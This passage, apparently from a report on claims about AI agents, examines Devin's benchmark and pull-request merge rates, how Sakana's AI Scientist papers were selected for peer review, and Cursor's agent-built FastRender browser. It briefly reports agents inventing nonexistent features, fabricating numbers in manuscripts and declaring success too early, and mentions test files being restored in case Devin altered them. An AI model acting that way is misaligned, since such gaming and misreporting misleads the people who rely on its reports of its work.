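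The same footage supports a reasonable case for Devin. Given one sentence and a link, it got someone else's computer-vision models running, recovered from its errors and produced a report. Correcting its own mistakes is less impressive than repairing a stranger's code, but an agent that cannot do it will get stuck on almost any long job. Brown, who had good reason to be dismissive, acknowledged that the result was impressive apart from the claims about Upwork.

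Devin's price also weakens the objection that it was slow. It later went on sale from $500 a month. If that covered constant use, which is a generous assumption, six hours would cost about $4. A developer charging $100 an hour, a plausible rate assumed for illustration, would bill $60 for Brown's 36 minutes. Someone who can wait until the next day might prefer the slower option.

The saving disappears quickly, though, if a person has to check the work. At $100 an hour, about 34 minutes of reading Devin's code would use up the $56 difference, and the unnecessary code Brown complained about takes longer to read. The client would also have had to notice that the instructions, the main deliverable, were missing, and then write them or pay someone else to do it.

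## Devin's measured success rate, 2024 to 2026

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days after Devin's launch, gives its success rate as 13.86%, along with the number of attempts and the test conditions. That rate is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that Devin could earn money on messy freelance jobs. Users who tried Devin the following winter got similar results, 10% in one trial and 15% in another.

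### How SWE-bench works

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 tasks built from real GitHub issues in 12 popular Python projects. An issue is a bug report or feature request posted on GitHub, a code-hosting site. A model or agent receives the issue and the project's code as it stood at the time, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue.

The tasks come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 and kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. An agent's edits succeed if they make those failing tests pass without breaking tests that passed before, and there is no partial credit. The average solution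 changes 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right place to edit.

### Cognition's test

Cognition chose 570 of the 2,294 issues at random. Devin received a standard prompt with the issue description and a copy of the code, then worked for up to 45 minutes without further input. Beforehand, Cognition had set up the Python environment and deleted later versions of the code so that Devin could not look up the real fix. After each run, it restored the test files in case Devin had changed them. Devin resolved 79 of the 570 issues, or 13.86%. This is a genuine unassisted success rate because Cognition selected the issues randomly and counted all of them.

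Cognition graded Devin itself, but it published Devin's edits and the grading code. *MAGIS* (2024), which presents a rival system, counted 18 successes for Devin (12.86%) on the 140 issues that Cognition's sample shared with an earlier test of GPT-4. That count uses Cognition's results and is not an independent rerun. Cognition also disclosed that its figure might be too high, because Devin's underlying models had trained on code from these well-known projects and because an agent with internet access might find the real fix online and copy it. The company says it inspected the successful runs by hand and found no such copying.

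Some of Devin's failed attempts were nearly correct. To resolve one issue, it had to add an option to every function that loads a library's example datasets. It added the option to several but missed two, so the tests failed. A programmer taking over would have had little left to do, but a success rate counts this attempt the same as one that produced nothing.

Cognition then measured how much help improves Devin's results, which agent developers rarely do. Given the final tests along with the issue, Devin solved 23 of 100 sampled issues. That is about 9 percentage points above its unassisted rate of 13.86%, but with samples of this size the true gain could be anything from almost nothing to about 18 points. Knowing how many of the same 100 issues Devin could solve without the tests would have narrowed that range.

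Part of the gain came from information that Devin could not have worked out. In one task, the test required an error message with exact wording, so no agent could pass without seeing the test or guessing the wording. An unassisted agent therefore can't realistically get a perfect score on SWE-bench, and 13.86% slightly understates the share of problems Devin could fix.

### The comparison with earlier models

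Cognition compared Devin's 13.86% success rate with two earlier results, 1.96% and 4.80%. Both came from Anthropic's Claude 2, under conditions quite different from Devin's.

For the 1.96% figure, a search program chose which files to show the model by matching words in the issue. In about two thirds of the tasks, it found none of the files that needed editing, according to Jimenez and colleagues. For the 4.80% figure, the model received exactly the files that the real fix had changed. Cognition calls this second condition "assisted", meaning that the model was given the right files, not that a human helped during the run. In both conditions, Claude 2 had to write its answer in one go, without opening other files, running the code or reading error messages. Devin could do all of these for 45 minutes, and 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes.

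Cognition acknowledged that neither baseline was strictly comparable and used the higher one in its chart, which was fair. Its summary nevertheless says that Devin far exceeded the best "unassisted baseline" of 1.96%. That comparison attributes to Devin the entire benefit of using an agent instead of a model alone.

Other systems soon reached similar scores. In May 2024, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues reported in *SWE-agent* that their agent solved 12.5% of SWE-bench on its first attempts, within the margin of error of Devin's score. On the 140 shared issues, *MAGIS* reports 21 successes for its own system and 18 for Devin. Most of the jump from 1.96% therefore seems to come from putting a model in a good scaffold, which university researchers could also do.

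### Answer.AI's twenty tasks

Devin went on general sale in December 2024. Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of Answer.AI used it for a month on their own work and described every task in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. They counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. Devin succeeded at two of eight new projects, one of three research tasks and none of four tasks analysing existing code. It failed at all five tasks that involved changing an existing project.

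In the first task, Devin had to copy data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both services, told the user which menus to click to get the necessary credentials, and delivered a correct spreadsheet after about an hour. The user spent only a few minutes of that time on the task.

A later task was to make an app compare a user's input with values in a database and warn of any conflict. One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin's version to work, gave up, and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes.

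Another of Devin's failures would have looked like a success in a video. The team asked for a minimal example of a colour theme for a website, and Devin produced a page with buttons that looked right. But when the user tried to modify the theme, they found that it did nothing and that the colours on screen were the software's defaults.

Twenty tasks are few, and a confidence interval shows how much luck could matter. For c successes in n tasks, with p = c/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval runs between the two values of

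[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

If many people repeated such a trial and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true success rate. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples. For 3 successes in 20 attempts, it gives a range that starts below zero.

| Test | Successes | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
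|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, SWE-bench | 79 of 570 | 13.9% | 11% to 17% |
| Cognition, with the final tests supplied | 23 of 100 | 23% | 16% to 32% |
| Answer.AI | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |

Answer.AI's trial cannot distinguish a 10% success rate from one of about 33%, but it can rule out the agent that Cognition advertised. An agent with a 50% success rate would succeed at three or fewer of twenty tasks in only about one of every 800 such trials.

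The interval accounts only for chance, not for the choice of tasks. The team picked tasks from its own work, and three of the five changes to existing projects involved nbdev, an unusual tool for writing software in documents that mix code and text. Husain wrote that Devin struggled with such internal tools despite plenty of documentation. Excluding those three tasks raises the success rate only to 18%, because Devin also failed most of the others.

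The scoring was also open to dispute. One of the three successes was a research task about building a Discord chatbot. The code was not fully correct, but the user found it useful as a sketch. One of the inconclusive tasks was impossible because the hosting service did not support what the team had asked for. Devin spent more than a day on it and invented features that did not exist. The success rate falls to 10% under the strictest scoring and rises to 30% if every inconclusive result counts as a success.

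The team also helped Devin during the trial by answering its questions, correcting it and sometimes spending hours trying to rescue its work. Its unassisted success rate on the same tasks would probably have been lower than 15%.

### Ten tasks at Liquid AI

An engineer at Liquid AI, an AI model developer, tried Devin on ten tasks in the company's chat application the same month. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports one full success, one partial success and eight failures, at a total cost of $212. The full success was the simplest task, a mock database for testing other code. The engineer left a few review comments and merged Devin's work unchanged. In the partial success, Devin made a decent start on a new feature, but the engineer thought of a better design halfway through and found it easier to finish the job alone than to explain the new design. The other eight tasks still failed after rounds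 of correction.

One success in ten gives a confidence interval of 2% to 40%, so the result adds little precision to Answer.AI's estimate. It does show that the low rate was not limited to a team that uses nbdev.

Liquid AI kept its subscription anyway. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer judged the $500 a month a good investment and advised users to expect Devin to complete 30% to 50% of the work on a task and to finish the rest by hand. The engineer also liked to have two or three copies of Devin try different approaches to a problem, then continue with the best one. Devin still failed at some routine jobs, such as adding a common design tool to a nearly empty project.

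The two posts are compatible because they measure different things. An agent that does 40% of the work in every task has a success rate of zero, but it may still save an engineer hours a week. Those savings would support using it as a supervised assistant, but not as an independent freelancer.

### How well the figures agree

Cognition's 14% is close to the 15% and 10% that outsiders found. All three figures are far below what the Upwork video suggested. Someone who read only the technical report would have had a fair idea of what to expect.

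The agreement is partly a coincidence, though. SWE-bench consists of repairs and additions to well-tested libraries, while much of Answer.AI's list was new projects that a person judged by eye. The tasks most similar to SWE-bench were five changes to existing projects, and Devin failed all of them. Those failures are not clear evidence of a lower success rate, because an agent with a 14% success rate would fail all five tasks 47% of the time.

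A bigger problem is that the users tested Devin nine or ten months after Cognition did, and coding agents improved fast in that period. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists scores on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of the benchmark. One agent scored 22.4% in April 2024, another 57% that December and a third 71% in June 2025. If Devin kept pace, its benchmark score at the time of the user trials would have been several times the success rate users saw. A Stanford researcher who had also subscribed to Devin for a month noted this mismatch in *Hands-on Experience with Devin* and traced Devin's failures to poor communication, weak planning and a poor grasp of its situation. SWE-bench barely tests communication, since the agent gets one written request and has nobody to talk to.

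Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (September 2024) reported that Devin scored 74.2% on an internal benchmark modelled on customers' requests. Three months later, customers were getting success rates of 10% and 15%.

The 74.2% is an average score, not a success rate like the other figures. An AI evaluator scores each attempt between 0 and 1, so half-finished work can earn credit. Simulated users also answer Devin's questions during the run. Cognition had trained Devin on other tasks from the same benchmark, which would help it more with the benchmark's tasks than with tasks from elsewhere. Cognition describes only one task in full, building a dashboard from a data feed. It rated the task as medium difficulty, and Devin failed it most of the time.

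### Merge rates in 2025 and 2026

SWE-bench has since become less useful for comparing the best agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found no statistically clear difference between adjacent entries in the leaderboard's top thirty. Since 2025, most of the public evidence about Devin has instead been the share of its pull requests that people merge.

Devin's pull requests are easy to count because it opens them from its own GitHub account. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, used that account name to collect 24,893 of them for the AIDev dataset, which also covers four other agents. In projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, maintainers had merged 48.9% of Devin's pull requests by June 2025, compared with 76.8% of those written by people.

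Later studies used a longer version of the dataset and filtered it differently. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) counted only pull requests that someone had merged or closed. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also required a review or comment from somebody other than the creator, and found that Devin's rate rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks while the other agents' rates stayed roughly level.

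Cognition reported in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) that 67% of Devin's pull requests were now merged, up from 34% a year earlier. The newest public numbers come from Amplifying's *Devin*, a page on a site that tracks the use of coding agents.

| Source | Devin pull requests counted | Period | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2,729 in popular projects, a few still open | December 2024 to June 2025 | 48.9% |
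| Peralta and colleagues | 3,380 in popular projects, all closed | December 2024 to July 2025 | 53.6% |
| Pinna and colleagues | 2,252 closed, with a comment or review | December 2024 to July 2025 | 61.6% |
| Cognition | Number not given | 2025 | 67% |
| Amplifying | 63,599 on public GitHub | June to August 2026 | 60.3% |
| Amplifying | 83,590 on public GitHub | August to October 2026 | 70.4% |

Devin has very probably improved, since Cognition's figure doubled in a year and Pinna and colleagues independently found a rise. The measured rate also depends a lot on which pull requests are counted. The first three rows of the table draw on much the same data but differ by 13 percentage points, and Amplifying's rate rose by 10 points from one eight-week period to the next.

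### What a merge rate leaves out

A merge rate counts only work that reaches a pull request. Devin got stuck reading the web pages and stopped when Answer.AI asked it to collect papers from Google Scholar. That counts as a failure in a trial but would not affect a merge rate. This may be one reason Cognition's 34% merge rate for late 2024 was more than twice the success rate that either group of users measured around then.

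Users also decide which tasks to give Devin, and they learn from experience. Cognition recommends tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours and that have clear requirements and a checkable outcome. It also says that Devin cannot handle an ambiguous project alone and usually does worse when people add instructions midway. Customers who follow that advice will raise the merge rate even if Devin does not improve.

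Pinna and colleagues found that merge rates varied widely by type of task. Across all five agents, people merged 84% of changes for routine chores but 55% of those meant to make software faster. Devin's rate for bug fixes, the closest match to SWE-bench, was 45.6%, against 83% for OpenAI's Codex. Over the 32 weeks, Devin's work shifted towards new features, which people merge less often than chores or documentation, so an easier mix of task types does not explain its rising rate. Users may still have learned to choose easier tasks within each type.

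Getting a pull request merged is also a much looser standard than passing a test. Amplifying found that 86.9% of the Devin pull requests merged in the latest period had no review on record, and in a sample from August the median time to merge was 23 minutes. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of merged pull requests from the five agents in AIDev were merged within six minutes. Some of these were surely small, correct changes that needed no discussion, but others may have been merged because nobody looked closely. Russo also found that rejection depends more on the project for agents' pull requests than for people's, so a few busy projects with lenient review could raise the overall merge rate.

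Agents are also hard to compare because products open the pull request at different stages, as an employee working on GitHub's coding agents pointed out in the discussion thread *Tracking Copilot vs. Codex vs. Cursor vs. Devin PR Performance*. Codex users can revise or discard code privately before opening a pull request, so the attempts they discard aren't counted. This could explain some of Codex's lead over Devin.

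Finally, people often help Devin before a pull request is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined who wrote each commit, or saved set of edits, in 1,813 merged Devin pull requests. Only 56.9% of them had a sign on every commit that the agent had made it. These appear to be the same 1,813 merges that Peralta and colleagues counted among 3,380 pull requests. Counting only merges with no apparent human commits as successes lowers Devin's rate from 53.6% to about 31%.

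That 31% figure is rough and could be too low or too high. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treat an unmarked commit as human, so they will have missed some of Devin's own work. When Peralta and colleagues read 107 merged Devin pull requests, they found commits by reviewers in only 11. In another 14, Devin revised its code after a reviewer's feedback, which is also human help but leaves no human commit. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Devin's pull requests also drew considerably more comments than comparable human ones.

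A merge rate can also understate Devin's performance. Peralta and colleagues read 153 rejected Devin pull requests and found that the agent had clearly failed in only 37. They attributed 69 to other causes, for example because another change had already solved the problem or someone was only testing Devin. The remaining 47 had no visible reason for rejection. The merged work also seems to have held up fairly well. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed a repair within 30 days for only 3.7% of Devin's merges, though their method misses repairs in other files.

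In May 2026 Cognition announced that Devin wrote 89% of the company's code, up from 13% in December, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026). That share can rise because Devin succeeds more often, or because engineers give it more tasks and retry the failures. It does not measure how many attempts the code took. In November 2026 Cognition launched Devin Bots, which can oversee software projects for days or weeks, according to Shao's *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (2026). A project of that length may involve dozens of pull requests, and it could miss its goal even if people merged all of them.

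## Sakana's AI Scientist and its selected papers, 2024 to 2026

Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, announced an agent called the AI Scientist in 2024. Given a topic in machine learning, it generates a research idea, tests it in code and writes a paper about the results. In March 2025 the company reported that one of three papers by a second version had passed peer review at a conference workshop. Sakana said in the same announcement that people had picked the three from a larger pool.

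### How the system works

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe four steps that both versions share:

1. A language model proposes ideas, each with a planned experiment, and searches a database of academic papers to discard ideas that others have already published.
2. The system writes the code for the experiment, runs it and tries to repair any errors.
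3. It turns its notes and charts into a manuscript with references.
4. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, scores the manuscript and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

The first version modifies a working program that a person wrote, in a sequence of up to five experiments. The second version writes its own program. It also runs many variants of an experiment in parallel, tries to fix those that crash, and continues from the most promising one.

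People made different choices in each version:

| Choice | First version | Second version, workshop papers |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | People write a research goal and one or two seed ideas | People supply the workshop's theme and, for one paper, ask for applied topics |
| Code and data | People write the starting program | The system writes the code, but people pick the data for the applied paper |
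| Which ideas to test | The system | People |
| Which results to submit | Nobody, as the team submitted none | People |

### An independent test of the first version

A month before Sakana's workshop announcement, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) published *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, a test of the AI Scientist's first version in which they counted every attempt. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They had expected to give it only a prompt, but a third-year student had to spend about 15 hours writing the starting program, which trained a simple recommender on a small set of film ratings. The researchers supplied two seed ideas, and the system, running on GPT-4o, added ten more.

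Five of the twelve experiments (42%) failed because the system could not fix its own coding errors. Both seed ideas ran, so all five failures were among the ten ideas the system generated itself. With only twelve experiments, the 95% Wilson interval for the overall failure rate is 19% to 68%.

Some experiments that ran were still worthless. One was supposed to compare several settings of e-fold cross-validation, a technique for testing models, but the code used the same setting throughout. The system also reported that e-fold cross-validation was better than the standard technique without rerunning the standard technique for comparison.

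The AI Scientist's literature search was poor. The system labelled all twelve ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training models. Beel and colleagues blame this on the system's reliance on keyword matching. But the system's paper on e-fold cross-validation cited none of the earlier papers that used that exact name, although the database listed them.

The seven finished manuscripts had a median of five references, and only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Beel and colleagues compared the work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but called the speed and low cost remarkable.

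The seven manuscripts cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, and each took about 3.5 hours of human work. If all three manuscripts without numerical errors were usable, which is a generous assumption, each usable manuscript required $14 in fees and about eight hours of work.

The developers' own completion rates were lower than the seven of twelve (58%) that Beel and colleagues got. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the paper by Lu and colleagues, reports how many ideas the first version of the system turned into finished manuscripts. It finished 43 of 154 (28%) with GPT-4o and 81 of 154 (53%) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tried. Beel and colleagues may have got a higher rate because their starting program was so simple. The developers' figures may also be lower because the system discarded some ideas as unoriginal.

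Both groups also found that GPT-4o was far too harsh as a reviewer. Beel and colleagues gave it ten human-written papers, and it accepted only one, which human reviewers had turned down. In the developers' test, it rejected 88% of the papers that a conference had accepted. The developers now use o4-mini instead.

### How people chose the three papers

For the second version, Sakana chose the 2025 workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop welcomes negative results, so a paper could be accepted even if its idea did not work. That suits a system whose ideas often fail, but Sakana defended the choice by arguing that science needs somewhere to publish failed experiments.

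In their 2026 supplement, Yamada and colleagues list how many candidates they had for each paper. The reviewers' scores, out of 10, come from Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*, a public page with all three papers.

| Paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Reviewers' scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25, shared | 8 | 24 | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
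| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| Label noise | 25, shared | 6 | 7 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | | |

Some of the 37 write-ups must be alternative drafts about the same experiment, because the top-scoring paper had 24 write-ups but only eight experiment attempts.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives a different, earlier account. It mentions only about forty ideas and one manuscript per run, and doesn't state the number of runs. The later figures are itemised and probably more reliable.

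People screened the candidates in three rounds. First, they looked for ideas that fitted the workshop and that current models could realistically carry out. Then they dropped experiments whose code crashed or did not test the idea. Finally, they checked the manuscripts for broken citations, missing figures, duplicated charts and excess length.

For the pest-detection paper, the researchers also picked some real-world datasets and then chose an idea that suited one of them. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) omits this help, saying that people "merely" gave the system a broad topic and picked three papers. According to all the accounts, nobody edited the code or text of the submitted papers.

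The screening wasn't very effective. The label-noise paper reached the reviewers with broken citations and duplicated charts, two of the faults the last round was supposed to catch. It also had no results for its claimed comparison of remedies for label noise. If this was the best of seven write-ups, the other six were probably no better.

### What the organisers and reviewers knew

ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment beforehand. They settled on three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers, and agreed that Sakana would withdraw any that passed. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

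The paper on compositional regularisation, a training method meant to help models combine familiar parts in new ways, scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. Because of the planned withdrawal, it never went through the final step, in which the organisers could still have rejected it. Sakana AI acknowledged this in its announcement, and Lu and colleagues add that the organisers thought acceptance very likely. The announcement's title wrongly uses the word "publication", since the workshop never published the paper.

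Sakana's team reviewed all three papers and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions, compared with 70% at the workshop. In March 2025 the team suggested that all three might be good enough for the workshop, but in its detailed review it gave the label-noise paper 3 out of 10 by workshop standards and recommended rejecting it. The team considered only the compositional paper worth accepting, by a narrow margin.

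Reviewers saw that paper but not the code behind it. When the team examined the code, it found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, which makes the results less reliable.

The published reviews also suggest that the text misled at least one reviewer. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 thought the method acted on the network's hidden states (its internal memory), when it acted on the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each incoming symbol). The team had warned that the description could lead to this mistake. Another reviewer gave the paper a 6 and ticked a box saying they had quite likely not understood central parts of it. Passing this review is therefore a real but fairly weak standard of success.

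### What "one of three accepted" can mean

The one-in-three acceptance rate applies to papers that people had already selected. With only three papers, the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% Wilson interval of 6% to 79%. It is also weak evidence of how the system compares with people, because three papers that each had the workshop's usual 70% chance of acceptance would produce one acceptance or none about 22% of the time.

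The estimated acceptance rate for the whole pool of 37 write-ups depends on how well the selectors could judge quality. If they could not tell good manuscripts from bad, the three they submitted were effectively a random sample, and one in three is a reasonable but very rough estimate. If they could reliably pick the best, the accepted paper may have been the only acceptable one, which would make the rate about 3%. The true rate is probably well below a third, because the selectors had some skill and still submitted a paper as weak as the one on label noise.

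The result most resembles a pass@k score. The team tested three of the system's ideas, the system produced between six and 24 write-ups for each, people picked the best write-up, and one idea led to a passing paper. Counting one passing paper from all 161 ideas would give a success rate of 0.6%, but that is an unfair measure because the team never tested the other 158.

An unassisted acceptance rate should be calculated over all the end-to-end runs that the system started, including those that crashed. The system would choose the idea and submit one manuscript per run, and human reviewers would read all the manuscripts or a random sample. The system could also use its own Automated Reviewer to decide what to submit, since that is part of the agent. When the team adjusted that reviewer to workshop standards, it scored the successful paper above the bar and the other two below. That is encouraging,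 but people had already picked those three papers, so the result doesn't show that the reviewer could have found the good one among 37.

Yamada and colleagues state in their 2025 report that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one passing paper, "not what fraction of the time it can do so". They compare their role to that of a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. This is a reasonable defence, because the 70% acceptance rate for ordinary submissions also leaves out drafts that their authors abandoned. But a professor making that decision is doing skilled research work. In the abstract for their workshop talk, also called *The AI Scientist-v2*, the team says that verifying the system's output takes a lot of time.

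The team also argues that without the filtering, the same papers would still have appeared, alongside others and at greater cost. That is true, but giving all 161 ideas the same treatment as the three selected ones would have produced about 2,000 manuscripts, for a workshop that reviewed 43 papers. The team had good reason not to send everything to volunteer reviewers, but it could have paid reviewers to read a random sample.

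The figures for the two versions do not show how much the system improved either. Beel and colleagues measured how often code ran across all experiments on one topic, while the workshop's reviewers judged selected papers on other topics. The versions also differ in their underlying models, search method and need for a starting program. To measure the improvement, someone would have to run both on the same tasks, without selection.

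Sakana deserves credit for its disclosure. It announced the selection along with the result, published all three papers, including the two that failed, and released its code and its own critical reviews. Google had also admitted to showing favourites in its Gemini video, but it did not show the failures. Sakana's main omission was the number of write-ups from which people had chosen the three papers. Yamada and colleagues did not give that number in their April 2025 report either, so readers in 2025 could not tell how selective the choice had been.

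### Later publications and tests

*Nature* published the paper by Lu and colleagues in March 2026. Its abstract is more careful than the 2025 announcement. It says that the manuscript passed the "first round" of review and gives the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, but it does not mention the selection, which the main text describes. Sakana AI still wrote of "a rigorous human peer-review process" in its statement on the paper. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that the team admitted the workshop's bar was lower than the main conference's.

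The *Nature* paper also reports that manuscripts improve as the underlying models do, and that papers from recent models score, on average, close to the borderline for a workshop. These averages are more informative than a best case, though each covers only three to six papers. The scores come from the team's Automated Reviewer, which is now too lenient, the opposite of the fault Beel and colleagues found. It accepted 52% of the 2025 conference papers that people had rejected, while human committees in an earlier experiment accepted 17% of the papers that another committee had rejected. Rising scores are therefore decent evidence that the papers are improving, but poor evidence that a human committee would accept them.

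Outsiders have begun to study research agents without picking out the best results. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) examines how agents choose their questions in complete, unfiltered runs, along with the criticism that followed. It also cites research in which AI-generated ideas seemed more novel than experts' ideas but lost that advantage once the ideas were carried out. Choosing promising ideas on paper, as Sakana's team did in its first round, may therefore help less than it seems.

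*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compares both of Sakana's versions with other research agents, using several AI models as reviewers. This avoids relying on a developer's own reviewer, but it doesn't measure whether people would accept the papers. Trehan and colleagues followed four attempts at autonomous machine-learning papers in more detail. According to *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), they found six recurring faults, including agents drifting from their planned method when the work got difficult and declaring success too early.

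## Cursor's browser built by agents, January 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, announced that hundreds of agents had spent about a week writing a web browser called FastRender. It put the code online, but developers who tried to run the browser found that the published version did not compile into a working program.

### What Cursor claimed

Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor had set its agents the goal of "building a web browser from scratch". The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin showed the browser displaying web pages but did not explicitly say that it worked. He concluded that hundreds of agents could make "real progress on ambitious projects".

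Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, went further in a post on X, saying that the code was over three million lines long and that the system "ran uninterrupted for one week". His post is quoted in a Hacker News discussion headed by a comment from pavlov. Truell called the rendering engine, which turns a page's code into a picture, "from-scratch". He listed its components, including HTML parsing, layout and a custom virtual machine for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. He added that the browser "kind of works", was very far from matching Chrome's engine, and rendered simple websites "quickly and largely correctly".

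The two line counts may differ because the project contains copies of other people's code. One commenter in the same discussion counted about 1.5 million lines without that code.

*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Truell's post drew over 6 million views. According to its headline, the agents had worked "with no human help". The Decoder announced "a working browser" in its headline.

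### How the agents divided the work

Cursor began with agents of equal rank, which claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty of them got through only as much work as two or three, because most were waiting for access to the file. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor then gave the agents separate roles:

- Planners study the code and create tasks. They can start sub-planners for particular areas, such as the styling of pages.
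- Workers each take one task, finish it and submit the changes, without worrying about the rest of the project.
- A judge decides at the end of each cycle whether the agents should begin another.

None of these roles included making sure that the whole program compiled. Cursor had tried an integrator agent for quality control, but hundreds of workers had to queue for its approval, so Lin's team removed it. A later version also dropped the judge, according to Lin's February follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*.

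Lin told the software developer and blogger Simon Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine. Together they made about 1,000 commits an hour.

### The build failures

The pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) tried to compile the published code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* also reports that the developer checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had accepted recent changes even though the project's automated checks were failing. It had not provided build instructions or marked any version as working, so readers could not reproduce the pages in the announcement. embedding-shapes suggested that a browser from such an experiment should at least compile and display a trivial page.

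These findings are solid for the version Cursor linked to. But embedding-shapes went too far by adding that the browser had seemingly never compiled, because the swarm could make 100 commits in six minutes at its peak rate, and the project had nearly 30,000. According to the discussion under pavlov's comment, another developer got the browser running after two hours of fixing errors, though some pages reportedly took a minute to load. One commenter there believed the code had compiled about an hour before Cursor's announcement but had kept no notes to prove it.

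embedding-shapes also suspected that the agents had never run the compiler. That is almost certainly wrong, because Lin reports that hundreds of agents compiling at once had overloaded the machines' disks.

The failing automated checks are weaker evidence than the compiler errors. In a similar Cursor project, an Excel clone, only 247 of 160,469 automated runs had succeeded, and a commenter traced the failures to an exhausted spending limit.

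Lin said Cursor had tolerated errors for the sake of speed. In the interview in Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, he said that requiring every commit to compile would have created a bottleneck. He added in his February post that under such a rule a single typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. He said the errors did not accumulate, because agents usually fixed each one within a few commits.

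This fits what embedding-shapes found. When so many agents work at once, they can introduce errors as fast as they fix them, so 100 commits in a row can fail even if no single error lasts long. That does not explain why Cursor published the code in that state. Lin later wrote that such a system needs a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it before release. Cursor would have avoided much of the criticism by linking to one repaired snapshot.

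### The repair and Willison's test

The first version that embedding-shapes found to compile dates from 2:15 a.m. Pacific time on 16 January, about two days after the announcement. Lin, posting on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, said he had merged a newer snapshot of "the system's progress" that fixed the build. Instructions for building the browser appeared around 18 January.

It is unclear who wrote the fixes. Lin's wording suggests that the agents did, and at least one of the repair commits shows signs of Cursor's agent. embedding-shapes suspected a manual patch because the author names in the project's history kept changing. Two commits came from a default account name that is common on rented servers, while over 3,700 came from another account. This is weak evidence, since default names also appear when nobody has configured the software. Under a comment by Lin (wilsonzlin), another user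 asked whether the errors had been fixed by an agent alone, by an agent under Lin's direction, or by a person, and Lin did not answer there.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes following the new instructions on a Mac and getting a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon floating near one of them. His own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. The tab's title was garbled. He called the results very impressive.

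In the interview four days later, Lin and Willison loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN with JavaScript switched off, and all three were usable, if a little slow. Someone else, who had built the repaired code on a Mac, called it "tragically broken" and could not get it to display the Apple page from Cursor's promotion.

"Kind of works" fairly describes the browser Willison used, but "quickly" is harder to defend. The code Cursor published on launch day supported neither claim. All of the evidence comes from a handful of pages, some chosen by Cursor. Cursor's announcement did not include a pass rate on a public browser test suite, which would have shown how much of the web FastRender could handle.

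### Autonomy

Lin told Willison that a person could give the agents initial instructions and stop the system, but could not prompt the agents during a run. The longest run lasted about a week. If Lin's account is accurate, the agents worked unassisted for that week, which was a long time for AI agents in January 2026.

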